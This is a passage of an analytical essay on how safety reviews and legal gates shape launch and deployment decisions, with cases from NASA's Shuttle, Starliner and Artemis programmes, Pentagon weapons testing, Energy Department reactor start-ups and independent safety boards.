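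If a loss was more likely than not over 17 flights, the risk was at least 4% a flight, and the chance of flying 114 times without a loss would be about 1%. If a loss was just more likely than not over 100 flights, that chance would be about 45%. The Shuttle's history is therefore strong evidence against the 17-flight reading of the rating but almost no evidence against the 100-flight reading. Even under the 100-flight reading, the chance of losing an orbiter over the last 17 flights would be about 11%.

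Managers had also relied on past survival when they came to accept the O-rings and the earlier foam losses. In 2006, however, they had recorded the danger, and NASA's charts for the review (2006) list the ramps among four anomalies that engineers had cleared for only two flights.

Griffin's better argument was that the crew could still get home if falling foam damaged the orbiter. The Shuttle would still reach orbit, and the astronauts could try to repair it or shelter on the Station until they could return on Russian capsules or another Shuttle, which NASA was already preparing. O'Connor and Scolese agreed that the danger was to the vehicle and not directly to the people in it. The weak point was the rescue Shuttle, which would have the same ramps. O'Connor acknowledged that NASA would have no time to change them and would need a serious discussion before launching that Shuttle.

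Griffin also cited the date, since the President's budget had no money for the Shuttle after 2010 and NASA wanted to finish the Station before then. He said the agency had to "accept some programmatic risk and get on with it," and added that he would not wish to continue the programme after another major accident. As the official accepting the risk, he was entitled to use a political date this way, stating openly what he was willing to risk and why. It is harder to know whether the date also influenced his view of the probability, because he was judging the engineers' estimate and accepting the risk at the same time.

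Harwood (2006) reports in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* that O'Connor and Scolese signed the certificate as no-go and added by hand that they did not oppose the launch. O'Connor conceded that this looked contradictory, but he had voted no to make sure the decision reached Griffin. Normally a dissent leads to another review before a higher official. Griffin was that official, and he had already attended the first review and accepted the risk there. His presence saved time, but it also meant the dissent was heard only once.

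Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely.

### Starliner's launch and its empty return

Boeing's Starliner capsule first carried a crew on 5 June 2024, when Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams left for the Station on a test flight of eight to 14 days. An investigation report that NASA released on 19 February 2026 criticised the decision to launch them. Thrusters had failed on both the capsule's uncrewed flights, and tests before the first had shown that the thrusters could overheat. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the investigators found that NASA had accepted the risk without resolving the heating problem, and so had mischaracterised its severity.

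Isaacman blamed the inquiries that followed the uncrewed flights. Aerospace America reported him as saying that they had often stopped before finding a cause and had sometimes settled on the wrong one. The reviews also missed a gap in the propulsion system, which was supposed to bring the capsule out of orbit even after two failures. According to the findings listed by SpaceQ (2026), the system had lacked that protection since early in its development, but nobody noticed until shortly before the crewed launch.

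The schedule pressure came mostly from dates the programme set for itself and kept moving. Over the five years before the flight, it spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch. Isaacman counted more than 30 launch attempts and said they had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue," as Central Florida Public Media (2026) reported. As in the preparations for the Shuttle's return in 2005, a launch date that was always close left little time for a long redesign. NASA also wanted two companies that could carry crews, and witnesses told investigators that programme managers believed they could succeed only if Starliner flew.

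As the capsule approached the Station, five thrusters failed and it temporarily lost full control of its movement. The crew and the flight controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA then had to decide whether Wilmore and Williams should come home in the capsule.

The discussion began badly, with leaders of the NASA and Boeing programmes signalling early that they were ready to undock. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces a passage of the investigation report in which Technical Authorities, the Station programme and the flight operations directorate are described as feeling undervalued or ignored. It took a "governance intervention" to obtain more analysis before the final decision. One interviewee recalled colleagues asking "Why bother?" because the man in charge already knew what he wanted. Others felt that NASA had to show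 that the capsule was unsafe, when the burden should have been on Boeing to prove its safety.

The structure of the meetings made this worse. Under NASA's plan, Boeing chaired the mission management team, although NASA kept the right to approve any added risk to the crew. The investigators found that overlapping roles left people unsure who was deciding. The meetings had no published agenda, so engineers attended all of them in case the crew's return was decided at one.

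Formal dissent did not help much at this stage. In mid-August officials told reporters that nobody had dissented because no decision had been made yet, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024). That was a fair account of the process, but managers were already choosing what to test and which explanations to pursue. An engineer who waited for a final decision before objecting would have missed the chance to influence those choices.

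Further tests showed that a Teflon part in the thrusters swelled when hot and blocked the propellant. Engineers still could not predict how much use would cause a thruster to lose power on the way down. On 24 August NASA's leaders decided unanimously to bring the capsule back empty. Wilmore and Williams stayed until March 2025 and returned on SpaceX's Crew Dragon.

| | Launching with a crew, June 2024 | Returning without one, August 2024 |
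|---|---|---|
| What people knew | Thrusters had failed on both uncrewed flights | Five thrusters had just failed with a crew aboard |
| Response to uncertainty | Managers accepted the risk with the heating problem unresolved | Managers kept the crew off because they could not predict the thrusters' performance |
| Alternative | Another delay to a late programme | Seats on a capsule that already worked |
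| Visible cost of stopping | One more missed launch date | A stay of about nine months for two astronauts, and lost seats for two others |

Having an alternative may have mattered as much as any improvement in listening. The investigators noted that some leaders came from Shuttle operations, where a crew often had no other way home, and that this may have led them to assume they had to accept the risk. The option of sheltering on the Station made it easier to stop in 2024, although it had earlier made it easier to launch STS-121.

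Managers and staff also remembered the debate differently. Steve Stich, the programme manager, told reporters in September 2024 that there had been tension but he "wouldn't say it was a yelling screaming kind of meeting." One person the investigators interviewed said there was yelling, and several others mentioned unprofessional behaviour unprompted. The investigators' account is more convincing because they conducted 66 interviews. A manager who leads a discussion may be badly placed to judge how free others felt to speak.

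### The mishap that NASA did not declare

NASA's rules allow officials to declare a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" during a flight, but they did neither after Starliner docked. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said this left staff working from two incompatible assumptions. Some assumed Starliner would bring the crew home unless the tests showed a reason to change the plan. Others assumed Starliner was no-go, and another vehicle was the main plan, until engineers knew how to prevent the failures from recurring.

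A declaration would have made NASA's safety office responsible for the investigation and probably settled which assumption applied. Without one, the panel found, staff were unsure who could decide and who owned the risk. The panel praised NASA for putting the astronauts' safety first, as The Spokesman-Review reported, but it wanted the rules rewritten to make officials declare any event that affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft.

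NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, in February 2026, about 20 months after the thrusters failed. Grounds for that classification include a loss of at least $2 million and an unexpected departure from controlled flight. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Isaacman said the loss had exceeded the $2 million threshold a hundredfold. NASA had set its criteria in advance, but someone still had to choose to apply them, and the people running the mission had reasons not to.

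Engineers must now once again show that the capsule is safe before it carries a crew. Isaacman has ruled out another crewed flight until they understand and correct the causes. In June 2026 NASA and Boeing were still working on the propulsion problems, and Spaceflight Now (2026) reported that even the next uncrewed flight could be up to a year away.

### The Artemis II heat shield

In April 2026, four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II with a heat shield whose design had performed badly on its previous flight. The Orion capsule's shield is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars as it protects the capsule from the heat of re-entry. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in late 2022, charred material broke away in more than 100 places, leaving some holes over an inch deep. Ground tests had not revealed the problem.

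Engineers examined about 200 samples of the shield, according to NASA. They concluded that gas had built up inside blocks that were not permeable enough to release it, and that the pressure had cracked them. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* explains that the more permeable parts had not lost material in the same way. Orion's skip entry had contributed by giving the gas time to build up. In a skip entry, the capsule dips into the atmosphere and rises again before its final descent, which allows a more precise landing.

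NASA could have fitted a newer, more permeable heat shield. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), by the agency's inspector general, records that engineers were considering changes to both the shield's design and the re-entry path. NASA chose to keep the shield and bring Orion in more steeply, so that it spent less time in the conditions that had caused the cracking. The steeper path cut the distance Orion could travel after entering the atmosphere from 4,800 to 1,775 nautical miles, which left planners with fewer ways to avoid bad weather at the landing site.

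The crew had to trust the engineers' explanation of why the material broke away. If that explanation was wrong, the new path might not prevent it from happening again. NASA heard outside critics in January 2026, and its readiness review in March cleared the mission to fly. Hearing the critics before the review was better than leaving them to complain afterward, but January was late. NASA had long since chosen a new path over a new shield, and reversing that choice would have meant taking the mission off the calendar about three months before launch. Critics have a better chance of changing a design while engineers are still comparing the options.

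Artemis II splashed down on 10 April. The first inspection found that its heat shield had "performed as expected," according to Gizmodo's *So How Did Artemis 2’s Heat Shield Hold Up?* The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel later reviewed the data. Panel member Paul Hill reported that charred material had come away in about nine places and called the result "highly satisfying," according to Ars Technica's *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026).

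### Why a safe landing proves little

A safe landing does not settle whether the decision to fly Artemis II was sound, just as Sputnik V's later success did not settle whether Russia was right to approve it early. Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* nevertheless presented the landing as a bet that had paid off. Suppose that supporters of the Artemis II plan put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and critics put it at 1 in 20. The supporters would then give a safe landing a 99.9% chance and the critics 95%. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely to be right should therefore raise the probability of the supporters' view only from 50% to about 51% after the landing.

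The count of damaged places is better evidence, because NASA's explanation implied that a steeper entry would reduce it. A drop from more than 100 to about nine would be surprising if the engineers had got the cause wrong. This supports their theory, but one flight cannot show how much the damage varies between re-entries. The reviewers in March did not have this result, so it does not show that they had enough evidence.

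The Starliner case supports the same point from the other direction. The empty capsule landed safely in September 2024, and officials said that none of its problems during the descent would have prevented a crew from returning in it. Stich admitted that the landing was hard to watch for a team that had decided against putting the crew aboard. But a thruster on the crew module had failed on the way down, and investigators found that losing the thruster's one remaining backup would have killed anyone inside. Judged by outcomes alone, however, launching Wilmore and Williams was a success because they survived, and keeping them off the return flight was an expensive false stop.

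It would be fairer to judge each decision only by what was known at the time. In 2006, the man who accepted the risk had heard the objections in full, had a plan for the crew if he was wrong, and was approving only a few flights while engineers worked on a better ramp. All of this would have counted in his favour even if Discovery had been damaged. The managers who launched Starliner accepted a thruster problem they did not understand, and the crew's survival does not make that a better decision.

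### When a review becomes a ritual

A readiness review can keep its agenda, poll and signatures after it has stopped affecting decisions. Hale described one symptom at the STS-121 briefing. He said that before the Columbia accident, people would sit through a review without asking questions, then admit in the hall that they did not understand why it was all right to fly. In 2006 they asked their questions during the review. Starliner's engineers did speak up in 2024, but some had concluded that doing so was pointless.

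Another symptom is a review that covers every part of a vehicle but not whether the parts work together. Participants in a 2008 design review of NASA's Ares I rocket complained that the meetings were too large and that the review of the whole vehicle left out the problems found in its separate elements. That made it hard to know "if the parts added up to a rocket that will fly" (Cowing, 2008, *The Ares PDR Was Not As Smooth As NASA Says It Was*).

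Temporary permissions can also become permanent. NASA cleared the ice/frost ramps for only two flights so that someone would have to look at them again. If the same exception keeps coming back for review with a new date but no new evidence, as Mulloy's O-ring waiver did, the people signing it have probably stopped reading it.

The record of decisions gives a rough test of whether reviewers are catching problems. If one vehicle in 20 reached its review unready, and the reviewers caught every one, the chance of 60 consecutive approvals would be under 5%. But a long run of approvals might also mean that the review works well, because project managers who expect hard questions fix problems beforehand or postpone the meeting. To tell an effective review from a lax one, an agency could count how many reviews led to an extra test, a new condition or a later date.

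NASA centres' lists of formal dissents need the same care to interpret. A centre with no dissents for several years may have managers who settle disagreements early, or engineers who have given up objecting. Stich's memory of the Starliner meetings suggests that managers are poor judges of which it is, so an anonymous survey of the engineers would be more informative than asking them.

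## Writing the stop into law: weapons tests and reactor start-ups

NASA wrote its own readiness reviews and dissent rules, so an Administrator in a hurry can rewrite them. Only a vote of the legislature can change a go/no-go requirement set by statute, so a programme manager who wants to change one has to persuade people who do not work for the programme.

A statutory gate binds only the step it names. Its drafters must decide in advance which programmes it covers, what counts as passing, who judges the evidence and what a programme may do while it waits. A programme can use any of these provisions to get past the gate legally. US weapons testing and reactor start-ups provide examples of each.

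### What the weapons-testing law requires

In an operational test, ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic combat conditions. The test can reveal problems even in a weapon that meets all its technical specifications. According to the National Academies, Congress began requiring the Pentagon to report the results of such tests in 1971. In 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, Congress created the position of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation.

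PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces the current text of section 139 of Title 10, which governs the post. The president appoints the Director "without regard to political affiliation", and the Senate confirms the choice. The president can remove the Director at any time but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, can see any Pentagon record needed for the job, and can speak to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval.

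Section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars a major weapons programme from going beyond "low-rate initial production" until it has completed its operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the test plan in writing before the tests begin, and computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test. The manufacturer's employees may not help conduct the tests, except in jobs they would also do in combat.

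Afterwards the Director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The report goes to the Secretary of Defense, two under secretaries, and the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. The committees must receive the same text as the Secretary, who may attach comments. The Pentagon cannot make a final decision to move to full-rate production until the committees have the report.

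The law requires a report, but the Secretary can order full production even if the Director finds the weapon unfit for combat, although Congress will know about the finding. The Director also cannot stop low-rate production or keep a weapon out of combat. A clause that Congress added in 2006 requires the Director to report "as soon as practicable" after the Pentagon decides to use a weapon before the full-rate decision. The Director's closest power to a veto is refusing to approve a test plan, because the programme then cannot complete its tests.

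### The F-35 and low-rate production

Low-rate production has two sensible purposes, both given in the U.S. Code. It provides testers with weapons made the way the factory will make them, and it gives a new production line time to build up speed. But the law sets no firm ceiling on how many weapons a programme may build at this stage. If the planned number exceeds a tenth of the total, the Pentagon must tell Congress why, and can then proceed.

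The F-35 fighter spent about 17 years in low-rate production. The Pentagon ordered the first of these aircraft in 2007, and the Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in July 2015. In September 2018 a Marine F-35 attacked a target in Afghanistan. Formal operational testing began that December.

The Pentagon had planned to decide on full-rate production of the F-35 in 2019. However, the test plan included 64 trials in a simulator that could reproduce denser air defences than any test range, and the simulator was years late. Pilots finished the trials in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production on 12 March 2024. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 F-35s to the United States and its allies, including 142 in 2021 alone, while production was still officially low-rate. The US services had about 630, roughly a quarter of the number they planned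 to buy.

The statute did prevent a programme manager from dropping the simulator trials to speed up the full-rate decision, which came more than four years late. But the delay did the programme little harm because the factory kept building aircraft. Each delivery also made a bad test result harder to act on, since any fix would have to be made to hundreds of aircraft that squadrons were already flying. Supporters of early production could reply that older fighters were wearing out and that pilots learned things from the early aircraft that no test would have shown. That is a reasonable case for building some aircraft before the tests end, but a weaker one for building a quarter of the fleet. The law would have limited early production more effectively if it had required a further set of tests before each larger batch.

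### Interceptors by 2004

On 17 December 2002, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would begin fielding defences against long-range missiles in 2004, the year he would seek re-election. Six days earlier, an interceptor had missed in a test because the part meant to strike the warhead failed to separate from its booster. The first interceptor went into a silo in Alaska on 22 July 2004, a little over three months before the election.

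The administration had other reasons for acting soon. It was worried about North Korea's missiles and nuclear programme, Bush had campaigned for missile defence in 2000, and in June 2002 the United States had left the treaty that prohibited such a defence. These reasons explain why Bush wanted the system quickly, but not why it had to be in place by a particular year, whatever the tests showed.

The Pentagon described the first interceptors as part of a test site that could also defend the country, and it continued to develop the system after installing them. The system therefore never moved from low-rate to full-rate production, the step at which the testing law applied. The Director could examine and criticise the results, but could not delay the deployment by withholding a report. Congress did not give the Director an explicit right to send observers to the Missile Defense Agency's tests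 until 2008. It extended the production gate to parts of the missile defence system in December 2017, fifteen years after Bush's announcement.

In the next two attempts to intercept a target, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor did not leave its silo. Of the eight attempts from December 2004 to July 2013, three succeeded. All four attempts between 2014 and 2023 succeeded. The first test against a target with the range of an intercontinental missile took place in May 2017, almost 13 years after the first interceptor went into service.

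Defenders of the early deployment argue that an unreliable defence is better than none, and that the military can fire several interceptors at one missile. If each interceptor had the three-in-eight success rate of those first tests and failed independently of the others, firing four would give about an 85% chance of at least one hit (1 − (5/8)⁴). But interceptors of the same design share the same faults, so all four could miss for the same reason. Eight tests are also too few to measure reliability well, since three hits are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

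### Cutting the test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a large cut to the Director's office. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there. He expected the cut to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). He chose Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to perform the Director's duties and oversee the changes, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*.

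Counts of the office's earlier size differ. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, but a table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditor, GAO, adds up to 89. The order cut the number to 30, and it later recovered to 45. The office also lost all but one of its senior civilian posts. According to a letter to Hegseth released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), GAO had found that those posts put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes.

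The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, merged with others or been cancelled, so the staff cut does not explain the whole drop. But the shorter list makes the office look less stretched. On GAO's count of posts, the office had about 3.0 programmes for each authorised civilian before the cut and 3.8 after a partial recovery to 45 posts. With the 2024 list, those 45 posts would have had 5.9 programmes each.

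The order ended the office's contractor support within a week. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, had managed the office's test data, and staff lost access to it for about two months. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO reported this greater risk but no known case of a faulty weapon. Early cases would be hard to find because the office that would document them has lost staff.

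Staff were also concerned that the military services could avoid some required tests by using the middle tier of acquisition, a route for prototyping and fielding weapons quickly. The statutory production gate applies to major defence programmes, and in February 2026 the Director's office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee them.

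Hegseth has openly accepted the trade-off, saying in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that he would accept more failures in development to get weapons to troops sooner. A false stop can cause deaths here too, because soldiers can die for lack of a weapon that is still being tested. But that is an argument for asking Congress to require fewer tests. Keeping the requirement while removing the staff who apply it hides the change in the standard.

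Congress responded by amending section 139 in its defence act for 2026. The Secretary must now request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties and must fund its contracts with research centres. But the Secretary makes the first judgement of how much is enough. The act also requires the Director to ensure that testing "supports" the objectives of the acquisition system, which a Secretary in a hurry could read as an instruction not to slow acquisition down. Warren and her co-signatories wrote in August 2026 that GAO's findings showed the office still did not have what the law required.

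By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its annual reports from its public website. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) relays a defence official's explanation that adversaries could use AI tools to assemble the reports into a profile of American weaknesses. That worry is plausible for future reports, but many of those removed had been public for years, and anyone interested could already have copied them. Section 139 requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version that needs no controls on its distribution, but it does not mention a website, so removing the reports may not break the letter of the law. Publicity matters more for this office than for one with a veto, because an unfavourable report can stop a weapon only if someone reads it and acts.

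Enforcing the statute against an unwilling Secretary is a separate problem. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that Congress cannot legally enforce its requirements against an unwilling executive and has to use investigations, its control of funding or, in the extreme case, impeachment. Its willingness to do so depends partly on who holds the majority. Senator Jack Reed, who called the cut "reckless and damaging," was in the minority when Hegseth made it. After Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections, he is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

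### Two ways to authorise a reactor

A new reactor in the United States can start under either of two authorities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors. A developer must convince the Commission's staff that the design and site are safe, members of the public can ask for a hearing, and the process usually takes years. The Department of Energy can authorise certain reactors itself, mainly for research and testing. When Congress separated the promotion of nuclear energy from its licensing in 1974, it left this second authority with the side responsible for promotion.

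Under the Department's process, the developer first writes a safety analysis that describes the possible accidents and the equipment and rules that would prevent or contain them, and the Department approves it. An Operational Readiness Review then checks whether the finished plant matches that analysis. Reviewers inspect the hardware, question the operators and watch them run drills. They separate the problems that the developer must fix before start-up from those that can wait, and a Department official gives permission to start. The review is serious, but that official works for the Secretary of Energy, who works for the president.

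In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy. One of them, Executive Order 14301, directed the Department of Energy to set up a pilot programme and approve at least three reactors under it, with the goal of all three reaching criticality by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, with each generation of neutrons causing as many fissions as the one before.

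Another of the orders told the Commission to set itself deadlines of at most 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 for extending the operation of existing ones. Caps on the hourly fees it charges developers would enforce the deadlines, so a slow review would cost the agency money. The FDA's drug reviews have worked under a similar incentive since 1992, and approvals cluster just before the deadline, as described earlier. The order also asked for a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Pentagon had already tested. The Commission would not revisit risks that those departments had addressed, so a mistake in a review done for the July date could carry over into a commercial licence.

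### Three reactors by the Fourth of July

Four reactors reached criticality between 4 June and 4 July 2026, according to the trade magazine POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*.

| Reactor | Critical on | Site | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-0 | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Reactor Pilot Program |
| Valar Ward 250 | 18 June | Utah San Rafael Energy Lab | Reactor Pilot Program |
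| Deployable Energy Unity | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Nuclear Energy Launch Pad |
| Aalo Critical Test Reactor | 4 July | Idaho National Laboratory | Reactor Pilot Program |

When Unity started, Acharya and Tamborrino (2026), in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*, reported that the administration had met its goal. But Unity belonged to a different programme, and the order's goal was three reactors under the pilot. The Department met the target date with or without Unity, but if only pilot reactors count, it reached the goal when Aalo's reactor went critical at 12:20 a.m. local time on 4 July.

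All four achieved criticality at "zero power," meaning the chain reaction sustained itself but produced almost no heat. This satisfied the order, which did not require electricity or even useful heat. Reaching zero-power criticality is much easier than running a power plant, which also needs working cooling, shielding and power conversion. Valar had said in May that its own target for 4 July was power operation, which it called "a massive leap in capability and complexity," according to POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical*. By 18 June it had completed the zero-power tests and begun raising the power. Aalo's reactor was also a preliminary step, although the Department of Energy (2026) announced the result under the name of the wider project, Aalo-X. The company still planned to test its sodium systems before running at full power.

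Choosing an easy milestone can protect safety. A reactor that has run only at zero power contains little radioactive waste and needs little cooling after it shuts down. An accident would therefore threaten far fewer people than an accident at full power, although a sudden power surge could still kill workers nearby. If a president insists on a date, it is better to set it for this step than for a riskier one. The protection lasts only if the next step, raising the power, has its own gate and no promised date.

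The best-documented review is Valar's. The Department gave preliminary approval to Ward 250's safety analysis in February 2026 and final approval on 23 April, which allowed the project to move on to its Operational Readiness Review. The reactor went critical eight weeks later, on a site that had been empty nine months before. A short review can still be sound, especially for a small reactor with simple systems. A better test than length would be how many problems the reviewers told each developer to fix before start-up, and whether, as 4 July approached, anyone reclassified such a problem as one that could wait.

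Supporters see the programme as proof that long delays were never technically necessary. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the Department had been asked for three reactors and "delivered four." In Fox News' *Antares reaches reactor criticality under Trump pilot program, marking major nuclear milestone*, Antares' chief executive, Jordan Bramble, said that delays and broken promises had defined the American nuclear industry for too long. The Department called Mark-0 the first privately developed American reactor in more than four decades to go critical without ordinary water as its coolant. Physical tests can settle questions that years of calculation leave open, so starting small reactors early could also make later designs safer.

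Critics object that the Department was trying to meet a presidential deadline while judging whether the reactors were ready. Meeting the date does not show that the review was sound, because a lax review would have met it too. Four uneventful start-ups do not show it either. The more serious concern is that the Commission may rely on the results for more than the tests covered. A zero-power test gives good evidence about a reactor's physics but very little about whether its cooling will work after a fault at full power. The faster route could avoid duplicated work if the Commission accepts the Department's judgement only on matters that were tested. If the Commission accepts it on other matters too, the July deadline will have weakened a review that was supposed to be independent of it.

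### Four ways round a gate

These cases show four ways to pass a legal gate without meeting the standard it was meant to enforce. The last column of the table lists suggested wording that would make each one harder.

| Way round | Examples | Wording that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Redefine the milestone | Nearly 1,000 F-35s built at a "low" rate | Tie the gate to something measurable, such as the number built or the power level |
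| Exempt the programme | Missile defence until 2017; some middle-tier weapons | Cover systems by the harm they could do, whatever the purchasing route |
| Change the authorizer | Energy Department approval instead of a Commission licence | Require the same evidence from whichever body decides |
| Shrink the reviewer | The 2025 cut to the test office | Set minimum staff and funding in the statute |

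The first three leave evidence that an outsider can point to, such as a production count, a missing category in a law or a different signature on the permit. Shrinking the reviewing office is harder to detect because it continues to issue the same kinds of documents. Requiring its report before a programme can proceed gives some protection, since a shortage of reviewers should then delay programmes instead of letting them through. But the delay puts pressure on the remaining reviewers to write shorter reports or drop programmes from their list. The statute therefore needs to specify what a report must examine, and someone outside the department has to check that the reports comply.

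Closing every route would create a different problem, because a country at war may need a weapon before anyone can finish testing it, and a legislature can take months to grant an exception. The law can let one named official exempt one system for a fixed period, provided that the official gives Congress the reasons in writing and the tests continue. This exemption would work like a NASA waiver, except that the manager responsible for meeting the deadline could not grant it, and it would expire unless someone renewed it in public.

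## Outside safety boards and the removal of their members

The Secretary of Defense could shrink the weapons test office because it is part of his department. Statutory safety boards are outside the programmes they examine. Four of them cover American spaceflight, nuclear weapons sites, transport and chemical plants. They investigate, publish and make recommendations, and some officials have to respond by a deadline, but none of the four boards can forbid a launch or a start-up.

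| Board | Origin | Members | Who must reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | Apollo 1 fire, 1967 | Up to nine, for up to six years, chosen by NASA's Administrator | Nobody by a set date |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Concern over ageing weapons plants, 1988 | Five, for five years; at most three from one party | Secretary of Energy, in 45 days |
| National Transportation Safety Board | New transport department, 1967; independent since 1975 | Five, for five years; at most three from one party | Secretary of Transportation, in 90 days |
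| Chemical Safety Board | Bhopal gas leak and US plant explosions; law passed in 1990 | Five, for five years | Environmental Protection Agency and Secretary of Labor, in 180 days |

The president appoints the members of the last three boards, and the Senate confirms them.

### Advice: NASA's safety panel

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reports to both NASA's Administrator and Congress. It cannot compel anyone to give evidence, so it depends on NASA's cooperation. According to NASA, members held quarterly public meetings, watched managers make decisions, and talked to employees and contractors for the panel's 2025 report. This is good access, but the Administrator who grants it also appoints the members and can ignore their recommendations. All nine members resigned in September 2003 after criticism that the panel had been ineffective before the Columbia accident.

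The best recent test of the panel's influence was Artemis III, which NASA had planned as the first crewed Moon landing since 1972. In 2021, NASA hired SpaceX to build the lander, a version of its Starship rocket, for a flight in 2024. The date then slipped year by year to 2028. The panel raised many of the same concerns in successive reports, but NASA kept the plan.

In its report of 25 February 2026, the panel objected to untried steps that included refuelling the lander in space, docking it with the Orion capsule in lunar orbit, using new spacesuits, landing near the lunar south pole and taking off again, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*. Starship had made 11 test flights without reaching Earth orbit. The panel thought a lander was "probably not achievable" in time for a crewed landing within the next few years.

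Risks of this kind compound. If a hypothetical mission had six new steps, each with a 95% chance of working, all six would work only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). A rehearsal that raised two of them to 99% would raise the chance of all six working to about 80%. If the rehearsal is close to Earth, a crew in trouble can also be home within hours.

The test flight that Isaacman added two days after the report was such a rehearsal. Artemis III would now fly in 2027 and stay in Earth orbit, where astronauts would dock with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin were building. The first landing would move to Artemis IV. CBS News reported that Isaacman acknowledged the changes directly addressed the panel's points but denied any collaboration.

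The timing supports his view that the report itself did not cause the redesign. Officials said that SpaceX, Blue Origin, Boeing and the other main contractors had already agreed, which is unlikely to have happened in the two days after the report came out. On the day of its release, Isaacman said that NASA was "already on the path to implementing change" and that the report added urgency. But the panel had been making the argument for years, in public and in NASA's own meetings, so Isaacman could have picked it up without working with the panel. He was also new to the job. His predecessors had heard similar warnings and kept the old plan, which suggests that the panel's advice had no effect until an Administrator was receptive to it.

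The redesign changed the order of the flights, but NASA still aimed to land in 2028, now with one or possibly two missions. The panel had doubted that a lander could be ready by then.

### Recommendations that need an answer

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board after the Chernobyl accident drew attention to America's old reactors and plutonium plants, whose safety the Department of Energy had largely overseen on its own. The law requires the Board's five members to be respected experts in nuclear safety, according to its *DNFSB Board*. They can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and their staff inspect the sites. The Board covers only defence facilities, so it had no role in the pilot reactors that started up in the summer of 2026.

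The Board's strongest tool is the formal recommendation. The Board first sends a draft to the Secretary of Energy for comment, then publishes the final text. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing, though the Board can extend the deadline. If the Secretary rejects it, the Board can reaffirm its position and make the Secretary decide again. If the Secretary accepts it, the Department has 90 days to produce a plan, and it must explain itself to Congress if the work will take more than a year. If the Board finds an imminent or severe danger, the recommendation also goes to the president, who makes the decision.

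The Secretary can therefore reject the Board's advice, but must do so publicly and give reasons. An official who wants to start a plant by a promised date would have to explain in print why the Board's objection does not matter.

Even after the Secretary accepts a recommendation, the work can run years late, as it did with one the Board issued in May 1994. At Hanford, in Washington state, spent reactor fuel was corroding in two storage pools close to the Columbia River. One pool had leaked and could not be relied on to survive an earthquake. The Board warned that hazards like this across the weapons complex could become imminent within two to three years. The Department accepted the recommendation that August and planned to empty the pools by the end of 1999. Workers did not finish removing the fuel, about 2,100 tonnes in all, until October 2004, and they did not finish moving the radioactive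 sludge away from the river until 2019. The work might have taken even longer without the Board's repeated demands for progress, but nobody can measure that.

### Investigation after the event

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents. Its investigators can inspect wreckage, demand records and issue subpoenas. It cannot ground an aircraft, which is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

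The limits of this arrangement became clear after June 1972, when a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario. The pilots landed the plane. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require a safer lock, and vents to stop the cabin floor from collapsing if a door failed. The FAA let the manufacturer make voluntary changes instead. In March 1974, a door of the same type failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Soon afterwards, Congress separated the NTSB completely from the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA.

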